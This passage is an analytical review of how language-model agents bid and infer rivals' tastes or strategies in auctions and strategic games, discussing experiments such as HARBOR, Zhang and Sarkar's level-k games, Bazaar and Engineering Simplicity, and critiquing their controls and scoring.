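The experiment cannot show how much of the 9.1-point gain depended on profiling. The strategy module added 9.6 points when the agent knew the true personas. If it added as much for an agent with no profile, that agent would score 33.1%, slightly more than the agent with inferred personas did, and profiling would have contributed nothing. If the module were useless without a profile, the whole gain would depend on profiling.

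The module may well help on its own. Much of its advice, such as saving money for better houses and avoiding bidding wars, doesn't require knowing anyone's tastes. It also makes the model reason about each bid an extra time. Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* that extra reasoning can greatly affect profit in a different auction, where a language model competes with three rule-based sellers for customers. GPT-5.4 made $266 on average at its lowest reasoning setting and $1,936 at its high setting.

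The most useful control would keep the strategy prompt unchanged but replace the profile with ten zeros for each rival. A second control could give the agent a false profile, such as one with the two rivals' weights swapped. That prompt would be just as long and encourage the same tactics, so any advantage for the correct profile must come from its accuracy. To separate the effect of profiling from that of draining, the researchers could also remove the draining option and the advice that supports it.

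These tests would need more auctions. With profit rates varying by about 10 points between auctions, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require about 63 auctions per setting. Using the same houses in the same order in every setting could reduce that number. Including AucArena's simple rule-based bidder would also help, since a profiling agent that can't beat it has little practical use.

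### Why knowing tastes might help

Bidders can ignore their rivals in an English auction for one private-value item, and language models seem able to follow this logic. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that when the price rises on a clock, models from every family tested in its main comparison plan to quit at a set price. In HARBOR, by contrast, bidders who buy one house have less money for the next.

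Budgets probably keep HARBOR's prices low. In the three published examples, bidding starts at $200,000 on average and the houses resell for about $542,000. If these are typical, ten houses are worth about $5.4 million, but the three agents have only $3 million between them. Even if they spent it all, the average price would be $300,000, which is 29% of the way from the starting price to the resale value. Assuming every house sold, the baseline's combined profit rate of 69.8% implies that prices rose 30% of the way.

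An agent can use rivals' tastes to avoid competition. Suppose it has $300,000 left, and a farmhouse and a city house remain, each starting at $200,000 and worth $500,000. A rival with a farmer persona wants only the farmhouse. The agent would make $200,000 by winning the farmhouse for $300,000, but $300,000 by waiting and buying the city house at the starting price. It could also bid up the farmhouse to drain the rival's budget. That may be unnecessary even if the rival has enough money to compete for the city house, because the rival doesn't want it.

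Avoiding competition seems to have mattered more than draining, judging by the bidders' combined profits. Draining mostly transfers profit between bidders. In the clock and painting example, the museum gained exactly what the hotel lost. In HARBOR, the agent with inferred personas and the six-option strategy gained 9.1 points over the baseline, but its rivals lost only 3.1 points combined. The other 6.0 points must have come from lower prices or from selling houses that would otherwise have gone unsold. Draining could still have contributed, because a drained rival may be unable to meet the next starting price, leaving other bidders to buy the house cheaply. The rivals' losses are also small compared with the usual variation between auctions.

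The trained strategy provides further evidence. Jiang and colleagues created it by fine-tuning a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to recommend bidding or withdrawing. A second model scored pairs of its answers, and the training favoured the higher-scoring one. When GPT-4o sorted 273 of the fine-tuned model's recommendations into the six options, 46% were to bid on a top-priority house, 31% were to avoid a bidding war, and none were to drain a rival's budget. The agent using this strategy still gained 6.6 points over the baseline, although that gain could be due to chance.

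Jiang and colleagues suggest that the training method steers models towards harmless tactics. A simpler explanation is that the model was following its instructions, which were to use rivals' preferences to win its own high-priority houses at a good overall profit. Unlike the six-option prompt, these instructions never mentioned draining. The scoring model also gave its top mark only to advice that took later high-priority houses into account.

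### When everyone profiles

The second-order setting adds an instruction to work out how rivals see the test agent and how they might respond. In one example, the agent bids $195,000 for a rural property, and a rival quickly withdraws. The agent infers that this rival has recognised its farmer persona and will avoid competing for farms. It decides to be less predictable and to look for bargains among other houses. The agent doesn't consider that the rival may simply have thought the price too high.

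The test agent's profit rate in this setting was 22.68%, slightly below the baseline. Jiang and colleagues introduced second-order reasoning here, but they also gave both rivals the profiling and strategy modules, which the rivals lacked in the other settings. The result reflects both changes, so it does not show that second-order reasoning is useless.

The rivals are a better comparison because they had everything the test agent had except the second-order prompt. They made 24.42% and 25.01%, so the extra prompt brought no visible benefit, although differences of about 2 points could easily be chance. A cleaner test would compare this setting with one in which all three agents profile rivals and use strategy but none reasons about how others see it.

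Jiang and colleagues say that competition intensified when all the agents inferred each other's beliefs. The combined profit rate of 72.1% was lower than when only the test agent had a profile, but slightly higher than the baseline's 69.8%. So there is no sign that universal profiling made the agents worse off than having no profiles. But the test agent lost its advantage over its rivals, as happened in the first-price example once both bidders knew each other's values.

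### How far the result extends

All the agents in an auction used the same model, so the test agent was profiling copies of itself with different personas. Rivals running on other models, or human buyers, might have tastes that are harder to infer. The researchers also measured the accuracy of profiles with GPT-4o but tested their effect on profit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results therefore don't show how accurate the profiles in the main experiment were, or whether auctions with better profiles produced higher profits.

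Much stronger models have appeared since Jiang and colleagues presented the study in December 2025. No one appears to have published a replication of its profiling result. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt AucArena as one of ten test environments for language-model agents, but AucArena has no personas to profile.

Ahmed and colleagues designed an auction that comes closer to an updated test of whether agents can profit from what they observe. Their agents see the winning offer after each sale and keep written notes on what each customer wants. The researchers tested 11 newer models, mostly with ten runs per setting, and reported how much the results varied. The best setting, with Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $2,976 in profit, about twice as much as the better of two standard learning algorithms but less than a third of what an agent with perfect hindsight could have made.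 The experiment doesn't isolate the value of profiling competitors, because no version adds or removes competitor profiles while keeping everything else the same.

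## Can language models infer a rival's strategy from its record?

HARBOR's agents inferred their rivals' tastes, but a profile can also describe a rival's strategy. To test whether language models can infer strategies, researchers have had them play small games against opponents whose behaviour the researchers control.

### Measuring how deeply models reason

Earlier tests measured how deeply the models themselves reason. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six models of the GPT-4o generation play each other in 15 simple games, each repeated for 30 rounds, and fitted a level-k model to their choices. The models' average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 when they saw no history, and from 1.03 to 1.54 when the prompt listed every earlier round. Camerer and colleagues found an average of about 1.5 for people. The estimates depend on the statistical model. Without history, Llama 3.1's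 level was 1.13 in the level-k fit, the highest of the six, but only 0.75 in a cognitive hierarchy fit.

Some games cannot reveal a player's reasoning level. In the prisoner's dilemma, which *CHBench* includes, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so every level from 1 up defects. Private-value auctions with uniformly distributed values have the same drawback.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give another example. Two players each claim part of a pool of goods, and neither gets anything if the claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims a quarter of the pool, a level-1 player claims the other three-quarters, and a level-2 player claims a quarter again. A claim of a quarter could therefore come from a player who reasons two steps ahead or one who doesn't reason at all. A game can measure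 a player's level only if each level being tested leads to a different action.

### Telling models a rival's level or showing its record

Zhang and Sarkar built four games that meet this condition. One is an all-pay auction for a prize worth 12 to both bidders, who each bid a whole number from 0 to 10. A level-0 bidder cautiously bids 0, a level-1 bidder bids 1, and each higher level bids one more, so a bid of 6 can come only from a level-6 bidder.

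In a modified version of the 11–20 game, players ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and get a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the other player. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68 and level 2 for 66. The new numbers prevent a model from repeating the published answer. In a Nash demand game, two players claim shares of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the lower claimant gets 80% of its claim and the other gets nothing.

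In these three games, a model could find the right action for a high level by noticing that the action changes by the same amount at each level. The fourth game, Ring 11–20, guards against this shortcut. Its five players sit in a circle, and the actions for successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on.

The researchers tested four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B) against opponents of levels 0 to 9. Sometimes the prompt gave the opponent's level. Otherwise, the model could only look up 30 of the opponent's past actions. In both cases, the correct answer was the action one level above the opponent's. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models, using the clearest records.

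| Game | Told the level | Shown 30 actions | Shown 30 actions, within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% | 81–90.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% | 56–71% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% | 77.5–89.5% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6% |

When told an opponent's level, the models reasoned accurately to a depth that few people reach. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest scores, mainly because it stopped one step short against higher-level opponents, although it calculated each best response correctly.

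When the models had to infer the level, their accuracy stayed high in the 11–20 game but collapsed in the all-pay auction and the Nash demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much less accurate when they must infer a strategy from past play, but the scoring exaggerates this drop.

### Why low scores need not mean poor inference

The scoring counts an answer as correct if it is the best response to the rival's most common action. But the researchers generated the records with random errors, so the records also include other actions. In the all-pay auction, a level-5 rival bids 5 about 63% of the time and 6 about 23% of the time, and most of its other bids are higher. A bid of 6 counts as correct and earns 3.0 on average against this rival, but a bid of 7 earns 3.9 because it also beats the rival's bids of 6.

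The scored answer is the most profitable bid only against a level-9 opponent. Against levels 1 to 8, the most profitable bid is one higher than the scored answer. The level-0 opponent's record consists of random bids, so the most profitable response is 10, while the scored answer is 1. A bidder who always maximised expected profit would therefore score 10% for exact matches and 90% for answers within one level. The models' scores of 10–18% and 77.5–89.5% are close to these, so they are not evidence that the models misread the records.

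The other games have the same problem to different degrees. By the same calculation, a player who maximised its expected payoff would score 80% in the 11–20 game, 44% in Ring 11–20 and 0% in the Nash demand game. In the 11–20 game, the answer counted as correct against a level-9 opponent is 50, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar treat this as falling back on the level-0 choice. But asking for 50 earns about 68 on average against that opponent, while asking for 70 always earns at least 70.

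The models' written statements about their opponents are better evidence of what they inferred. With the clearest records, their stated predictions closely matched the opponent's level, even when the scoring marked their final action as wrong. This test was fairly easy because one number usually made up well over half the record. A program could find that number by counting past bids, without modeling levels of reasoning.

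### Noisier records

Zhang and Sarkar also used two noisier kinds of record. In the all-pay auction, the level-5 rival makes its usual bid of 5 63% of the time in the least noisy setting, 26% in the middle setting and 14% in the noisiest. At 14%, a record of 30 bids would contain about four 5s and almost as many 6s. Accuracy fell in both noisier settings, and the overall totals imply that it averaged about 5% across them. The models' stated predictions also stopped matching their actions.

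Some of this drop also comes from the scoring. In the 11–20 game with the middle setting, the scored answer against a level-5 opponent earns about 64 on average, less than the 70 earned by asking for 70. But the noisier records contain less information, and real bidding records could be even noisier because a bidder's values also change between auctions.

### Writing about what the rival thinks

A model can use second-order theory of mind here by reasoning about what the opponent expects it to do. Zhang and Sarkar used another language model to check each written chain of reasoning for this, such as a statement that the opponent expects a particular choice. The table covers the trials in which models had to infer the level.

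| Model | Trials with such a statement | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65.7% | 21.4% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.3% | 20.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 28.3% | 29.6% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 40.3% | 19.3% |

All four models were more accurate when they wrote such a statement, but this is only a correlation. A clear record may make a model more likely to discuss the opponent's reasoning and also make the right answer easier to find, and the type of game could have the same effect. The pattern does not hold across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made these statements least often, yet the table implies that its overall accuracy was about 21%, compared with 17–18% for the others.

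Researchers could test whether the reasoning itself helps by adding or removing these statements while keeping the record the same. Fish and colleagues similarly inserted passages about price wars into their pricing agents' reasoning.

### Learning in a market that changes

Ahmed and colleagues designed a richer test, an auction called Bazaar. In each of about 80 rounds, the language model and its three rule-based rivals make sealed offers to 24 customers. Each offer is a price and one of 125 products, which combine three features at five levels of quality. Each customer has hidden tastes and chooses the offer whose value to them most exceeds its price. Every seller then sees the winning product and price, but not the losing offers.

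Each rival in Bazaar always offers the same product and sets a separate profit margin for each customer. It raises that margin by $1 on average after a sale and cuts it by $0.50 on average after losing. A seller who worked this out could let a rival win several times and then undercut its raised price. Customers are harder to learn about, because each values the three features differently and the seller has to search among many products. Bazaar therefore tests learning about customers more than learning about rivals.

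At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 won 68% of the sales at an average profit of $2.39. It earned the most, but only 32% of the hindsight maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78% but averaged only $1.83 on each, so it earned less overall. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that Gemini lost more potential profit by charging too little on the sales it won than by losing sales.

Between rounds 31 and 40, half of the customers swapped their tastes for two features, and the sellers received no warning. The fastest learners, GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, were among the worst at adapting. They had raised their win rates by 46 and 40 percentage points over the first 30 rounds. With the customers whose tastes changed, both ended about 19 points below their earlier peaks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 3 points above its own. The comparison covers only seven models, and the win rates of those that had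 learned the most also had the most room to fall.

A seller can mistake a change in a customer for a change in its rivals. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had won 30 of 34 sales to one customer with the same product. When that product began to lose, the model called the first loss an anomaly and cut its price. It later concluded that its competitors had lower base costs, when in fact the customer's tastes had changed. It went back to the old product at the lowest price it could charge and lost all of the last 35 rounds with that customer. A bidder who starts losing auctions faces a similar problem, since its rivals' values, budgets or strategies may have changed.

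### Comparing the models with simple algorithms

Ahmed and colleagues also ran two bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options and tracking the results. Thompson sampling, which chooses an option more often when it seems more likely to be the best, earned $1,426, more than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 earned at their default settings. The other algorithm, EXP4, earned $1,023. After the change in tastes, Thompson sampling took about 30 rounds to regain its earlier win rate, while the best language models took 5 to 10.

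The comparison favours the language models, because the algorithms were given only whether they had won. The language models were also given the winning product and price, which can reveal what a customer wants even after a loss. The algorithms also counted all wins equally, whether the margin was $1 or $12. A fairer baseline would learn from the winning offers and from its own profit.

A smaller experiment came closer to testing whether models can exploit their rivals. The researchers gave the rivals a cost advantage with 8 of the 12 customers, so the language model could win those customers only after a rival had raised its price. Over 30 rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro made $297, GPT-5.4 made $234 and Claude Opus 4.6 made $202. Each figure is an average of only three runs. The researchers do not report what a seller who knew the rivals' pricing rule would have earned, so it is unclear how much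 of the possible profit the models captured.

### Agents that keep explicit hypotheses

Language models may infer strategies better if they write down several possible explanations and test each one. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, built such an agent with GPT-4o. It proposes hypotheses about its opponent, such as "the opponent counters my previous move", and uses the three best ones to predict the next move. After seeing the move, it updates each hypothesis's score V by the rule

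V ← V + 0.3(r − V),

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent trusts a hypothesis once its score reaches 0.7. From a starting score of 0, this takes four correct predictions in a row. A single mistake then brings the score back below 0.7, so the agent can quickly drop a hypothesis when the opponent changes.

This method suits games with few possible moves but would need changing for auctions. A rival who always bids half its value, and gets a new value each time, will rarely bid exactly the predicted amount, so the agent would reject the correct hypothesis. To avoid this, the agent could weight each hypothesis by the probability of the observed bid under it, as Bayes' rule does.

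Liu, Zhang and Wen compared the full agent with an earlier version that predicts opponents but lacks the modules for reviewing past mistakes and revising strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the two versions did about equally well against opponents who always made the same move. Against opponents who rotated their moves or copied the agent's last one, the earlier version's gains were inconsistent and the full agent did better. HARBOR showed a similar pattern. Knowing rivals' true tastes added only 2.7 points to an agent's profit rate unless the agent also had the strategy module.

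Prediction can even hurt if it leads an agent to ignore how its opponent will react. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the earlier version defected against an opponent who copied its previous move. This earned 10 points once but only 2 in each later round, while steady cooperation would have earned 6 a round. A bidder makes the same mistake if it starts a bidding war by outbidding a rival who is holding prices down.

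GPT-4o without any added modules earned the most, ahead of the full agent, against three of the six opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers ran each game only five times and did not test a newer model. They prove that the full agent eventually finds the best response, but assume that the opponent's strategy never changes and that the agent considers the correct hypothesis. The second assumption resembles the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires.

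### Results from an open competition

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a much larger test, a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. Its dataset contains 29,571 games of four kinds. The closest to sealed bidding is Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide a fixed number of troops among three battlefields. The player with more troops on a battlefield wins it, much as the highest bid wins an item. The players meet for several rounds and can learn from each other's earlier choices.

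Small trained agents did surprisingly well. One team trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by trial and error. Its agent came first in the open division for Colonel Blotto and two other games combined, just ahead of an agent that used GPT-5 without extra training. Another team's network had only 6.8 million parameters and won 78.4% of its Colonel Blotto games. Language models helped train that network but did not choose its moves.

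Giving an agent more memory did not always help. In Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, an agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7% when researchers added modules for memory and deduction. After they trained the agent on examples from a stronger model, it won 45% of games with the same modules. In *CHBench*, by contrast, untrained models reasoned at higher levels when they could see earlier rounds. They received an accurate list of past moves, while the Secret Mafia agent probably had to rely on its own unreliable summaries.

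The rankings are only indirect evidence of skill at reading opponents, because agents could also win when others broke the rules. Half of the final-stage Secret Mafia games contained an invalid move, compared with 8.5% of the Colonel Blotto games. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which covers 1,855 games with seven leading models, identifies invalid responses and prompt wording as the main problems in measuring strategic reasoning.

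Even real success against one set of opponents may not carry over to others. In Colonel Blotto, one team's trained agents became too specialised in beating particular troop allocations. *MINDGAMES* concludes that many agents seemed to learn to exploit the opponents they met in training, but not to model new ones. Such an agent could do well in an auction against familiar rivals but lose its advantage when a new bidder joins.

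## Where common knowledge of rationality fails for language models

A bidder with no useful record of a rival can still consider what a rational rival would do. Auction models predict this by assuming common knowledge of rationality. They usually also assume that bidders correctly predict how others turn values into bids and agree on how likely each type of rival is. Language models can violate any one of these assumptions without violating the others, and the consequences for a bidder who profiles them depend on which one fails.

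### What rationality alone predicts

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalizable bidding in first-price auctions*, work out what common knowledge of rationality implies when bidders' beliefs about each other may be wrong. They call a bid rationalizable if a rational bidder could make it while believing that its rivals are rational, that they believe the same about others, and so on. They also assume that bidders think any bid above zero has some chance of winning.

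Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one has a value of 80. A rational bidder never bids its full value, because it could not make a profit. If the bidder knows that its rival is rational, it expects the rival to bid less than the rival's own value. A bid of 40 would then win at least 40% of the time and earn at least 16 on average. Any bid above 64 would earn less than 16 even if it always won, so the bidder can rule it out. Repeating this reasoning without limit lowers the ceiling only to about 62, which is still well above the equilibrium bid of 40.

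Common knowledge of rationality is consistent with any bid between 0 and about 62. It is rational to bid 5 if you expect the rival to bid even less, or 60 if you think that weak rivals bid as much as they sensibly can and that strong rivals all bid just under 60. Battigalli and Siniscalchi conclude that introspection alone cannot justify the equilibrium prediction. They also doubt that experience quickly corrects beliefs, since bidders usually see each other's bids but not the values behind them.

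The prediction can be sharper when bids and values come in discrete steps. *On Rationalizability and Beliefs in Discrete Private-Value First-Price Auctions* (Robles and Shimoji, 2012) gives conditions under which only one bid is rationalizable for each value. It extends work by Dekel and Wolinsky, whose result requires many bidders, but the newer conditions do not always require them.

In a second-price auction with private values, similar assumptions imply that everyone bids exactly their value. Second-price auctions therefore test language models' rationality better than first-price auctions, where almost any bid could be rational given some belief about rivals.

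### Bidding the same way under different rules

*Engineering Simplicity* tested four models from 2024 and 2025 in auctions with three bidders and private values from $0 to $49. The table shows the average bid as a fraction of value. In the third-price auction, the winner pays the third-highest bid, so equilibrium bids are above bidders' values.

| Bidder | First-price | Second-price | Third-price |
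|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

GPT-4o bid almost the same fraction of its value in first-price and second-price auctions. Its first-price bids alone would not show that it was irrational. With three bidders, a bidder with a value of 80 on a 0-to-100 scale can rationalize bids up to about 72, and GPT-4o would bid about 66. Its second-price bids are harder to justify, because no belief about rivals makes bidding below value better than bidding the full value.

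The models also wrote a short plan before each bid. In second-price auctions, the most common plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when the winner pays its own bid. With a value of $34, GPT-4o planned to "bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90. When a plan named an amount, the bid nearly always matched it, so the error was in the planning.

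The models bid much more accurately after two changes that a fully rational bidder would not have needed. In the first, the price rose on a clock and each model only had to decide whether to stay or leave. GPT-4o's bids averaged $3.30 below value in the sealed auction but $0.50 below on the clock, and Gemma's gap fell from $5.30 to $0.30. The clock did not show when rivals left, so the improvement came from the simpler decision. The second change was a written explanation of what happens after a winning or losing bid, which reduced the models' average error from $3.20 to $1.29.

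Stronger models made almost no errors under the standard rules, with an average error of $0.03 across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's habits are therefore a guide to bidders that use older or cheaper models, not to language models in general.

### Models compared with people

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with people by measuring the average distance between actual and equilibrium bids, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. The September 2026 version gives these results.

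| Auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 14.8 | 32.3 |

The figures for people are approximate because the researchers reconstructed them from summaries in older papers. They also calculated people's common-value errors from profits instead of individual bids. The ranking of the formats is more reliable than the exact gap between a model and a person.

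People and GPT-4o often made errors of similar size in opposite directions. In second-price auctions with private values, 67% of people's bids were above value and only 6% were below. When GPT-4o's bids differed noticeably from its value, they were too low 81% of the time. In first-price auctions, both mostly bid more than the equilibrium amount. A profile built from human bidders could therefore be useful against GPT-4o in first-price auctions but misleading in second-price auctions.

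GPT-4o did respond to some rules. In a simulation of eBay, the eventual winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 63% of auctions with a fixed closing time, compared with 7% of auctions that late bids could extend. People also bid late more often when the closing time is fixed.

GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025, bid almost exactly as theory predicts when values were private. But it failed to bid in the clock auctions, where it stated the best strategy at the start and never completed the price-by-price procedure.

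### Whether these errors can be exploited

Knowing that rivals are irrational does not always help a bidder exploit them. Suppose three bidders have values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and two of them always bid 0.85 of their value, roughly as GPT-4o did in first-price auctions. When rivals bid a fixed fraction of such values, the best response is the equilibrium bid, unless that exceeds the most the rivals ever bid. Here the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of value, which is never more than 67, while the rivals bid as much as 85. The third bidder should therefore bid two-thirds of its value, just as it would if it expected its rivals to play the equilibrium.

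The two rivals are still making a mistake by bidding 0.85 of their value. If all three bidders did this, each would earn 3.8 on average, and any one of them could earn 5.1 by bidding two-thirds of its value instead. A bidder who already bids two-thirds can't earn more by changing its bid, but it earns less than the 8.3 it would make against equilibrium rivals.

A model that bids far too little is more profitable to profile. Llama-3-8B usually bid below equilibrium in first-price auctions, and its average error was 38% of the average equilibrium bid. If every bid were too low by that percentage, it would bid about 0.4 of its value. A bidder who knew this and faced two such rivals would never bid above 40, and its average profit would rise from 13.7 to 19.0. Llama-3-8B, the weakest model that Shah and colleagues tested, is therefore the clearest opportunity for profiling in a private-value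 first-price auction.

In common-value auctions, rivals' errors can change the best response. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a 2026 study, tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek against simulated bidders that stood in for people. At high valuations, both models bid below their estimates, but not by enough to avoid the winner's curse. Feedback on earlier results reduced the curse. Equilibrium bidding was not always the best response to these models, especially when they bid aggressively. It also became less reliable with more bidders and more uncertainty about the item's value. The gain from adjusting to overbidders can still be small, as in the earlier second-price oil auction, because they leave little profit to win.

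### Prompts about other bidders

A bidder that understands the rules perfectly can still be wrong about its rivals. *Engineering Simplicity* tested whether prompts about rivals changed how the four older models bid in second-price auctions. The first-order prompt asked what the other players would do and whether that should affect the model's choice. The second-order prompt asked what the others thought the model would do, how that might affect their behaviour, and whether the model should respond. A third prompt stated that all bidders were rational and that this was common knowledge, then spelled out several levels of that knowledge.

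| Prompt | Average bid error | Plans that discussed rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.16 | 28% |
| First-order beliefs | $3.93 | 43% |
| Second-order beliefs | $3.87 | 51% |
| Common knowledge of rationality | $2.13 | 12% |

Prompting the models to think about rivals made their bids worse, though the effect of the second-order prompt could be due to chance. The evidence for the first-order and common-knowledge effects is equally strong. Both are statistically significant in the main test after correcting for the number of prompts tested, but neither is significant in a stricter test that treats the four models as four independent observations.

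In a school-matching task where students do best by ranking schools honestly, the same two kinds of question also increased ranking errors, from 4.2% to 5.1% with the first-order question and to 9.1% with the second-order question.

In a second-price auction, the best bid is the same whatever the rivals do, so the questions about rivals were a distraction. Models that already thought they should undercut their rivals probably took the questions as a reason to shade their bids more. These results therefore do not show that the models had false beliefs about their rivals. The same questions might help in a first-price auction, where the best bid does depend on rivals.

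The common-knowledge prompt is also hard to interpret because, besides describing the other bidders, it asked for the optimal strategy and whether there was one "that all rational bidders would converge on". This wording suggests that a single right answer exists. The models discussed rivals less after reading the prompt, so they may have stopped guessing what others would do and looked for a rule. Asking the final question without the statement about common knowledge would show which part helped.

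A prompt cannot create common knowledge of rationality in a real market, because each bidder sees only its own prompt. The auctioneer would have to announce publicly that all bidders are rational, and the bidders would have to believe it.

### What models expect of people

Ryan Liu and co-authors reported in 2024 that language models overestimate how rational people are. Newer models may do better. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) notes that language models have become better at predicting human behaviour, although they do not make decisions the way people do.

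People often miss even a dominant strategy. In one guessing game, two players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closer to two-thirds of their average wins. The lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) used earlier data in which only 12% of students chose 0, compared with 38% of professionals at conferences on economics and psychology.

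Overestimating people's rationality does no harm in this game, because 0 is still the best choice against a careless opponent. It would also have been harmless in Andreoni and colleagues' first-price auctions, where the students' overbidding did not change a rival's best bid. But in Rasooly's all-pay auction, a model that assumed the students would bid as the theory predicts would have lost money on average, because they bid so much that the best response was to bid nothing.

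Trencsenyi and colleagues also had agents write down what they expected the opponent to do before choosing a number. This step had no significant effect on how closely the agents' depth of reasoning matched people's. An auction experiment could test beliefs more directly by giving a model the same record of bids each time and changing only whether the prompt describes the rival as a person or an AI. If the model's bids changed, its beliefs would depend on the label as well as the record.

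Players can correct their beliefs through experience, even without common knowledge. In a 2025 article in Economics and Business Review, Siting Estee Lu analysed nine older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a guessing game with many players. In a single round, the models reasoned at levels between 0 and 1, below the levels found for people. Most moved towards the equilibrium when they played repeatedly and saw past choices, and they did so faster when their opponents followed fixed strategies that left less to guess.

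### When rivals run on the same model

The usual theory treats each bidder's type as a separate draw from a known distribution. Two rivals that run on the same model may be much more alike than the theory assumes. In *Engineering Simplicity*, about 40% of the plans for sealed second-price bids exactly duplicated another plan by the same model with the same prompt and value. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that groups of language models were more uniform than human society and more inclined to cooperate.

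The theory can still hold when bidders share a bidding rule. In the standard equilibrium, they all turn values into bids in the same way, and their bids are independent because their values are. The problem arises when a profiler is unsure which rule its rivals use. If one rival's bids suggest that it shades heavily, a second rival that is a copy with the same prompt probably does too. A profiler that treats the two as unrelated learns too slowly, but one that wrongly assumes they are copies will apply any mistake about the first to the second.

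Copies can also share errors about what an item is worth. Suppose four companies use the same model to value an oil lease from the same survey, and its estimate is $110 million when the lease is worth $100 million. The usual correction for the winner's curse relies on the losers having lower estimates, from which the winner can infer that it was too optimistic. Here every company has the same estimate, so the price can rise to $110 million without anyone dropping out early and revealing that the estimate is too high. HARBOR's agents similarly all overestimated resale values by 10%.

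A copy might also treat its own choice as a prediction of what the others will do. With three bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 100, each earns 8.3 on average if all of them bid two-thirds of their value, and 24.8 if all of them bid 1% of it. Copies that expected to make the same choice might therefore settle on very low bids. Under standard theory, this reasoning fails because a bidder chooses only its own bid. If the other two never bid more than 1, a bidder could always bid 1 and earn about 49 on average.

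The arguments in the last three paragraphs are theoretical, and the evidence of similarity does not show how large these effects would be in a real auction. Shah and colleagues ran each model only against copies of itself, so their results cannot show how a bidder's behaviour changes when it knows its rivals run on a different model.

Differences between model families could make profiling easier. Gemini 2.0 Flash planned to keep a profit margin far more often than Gemma did, while Gemma mostly focused on avoiding overpaying. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that Claude was more willing to take risks than GPT and Gemini. A profiler that learned which model a rival used could therefore start with a better guess about how the rival would bid.

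### Prompts that rivals cannot see

Knowing a rival's model is not enough to know its type, because the operator's instructions also affect how it bids. Attitudes to risk should not affect bids in a second-price auction, but in *Engineering Simplicity*, a prompt that made the models risk averse raised their average error from $3.20 to $4.71. A risk-seeking prompt moved Claude 3.5 Haiku's average bid from $0.50 below value to $8.40 above it. HARBOR's personas also influenced bidding without changing what a house was worth to the agent.

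An operator can also change a model's bids by accident, simply by describing the auction differently. When Shah and colleagues described a sealed second-price auction as if a price were rising on a clock, the share of GPT-4o's bids within 2% of its value for the item rose from 28% to 45%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 62% to 37%.

Even a strong model can misread unfamiliar wording. *Engineering Simplicity* includes a version of the second-price rules that calls the highest rival bid the "price to win". Claude Sonnet 5 had bid its exact value under the standard wording, but with this version its average error was $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium for a first-price auction instead of a second-price one. Values averaged about $24.50, so bidding a third below value would produce an error of about $8. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

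Hidden prompts make a common prior hard to justify. The card players in Vickrey's parlour game all knew what was in every deck, but nobody knows the full range of prompts that a rival's operator might write. One operator may ask for the highest profit, another for as many items as possible, and a third for a higher profit than the competition. Two bidders with the same evidence could reasonably disagree about how likely each prompt is. The operator can also choose a prompt after studying the market, whereas the cards were drawn at random.

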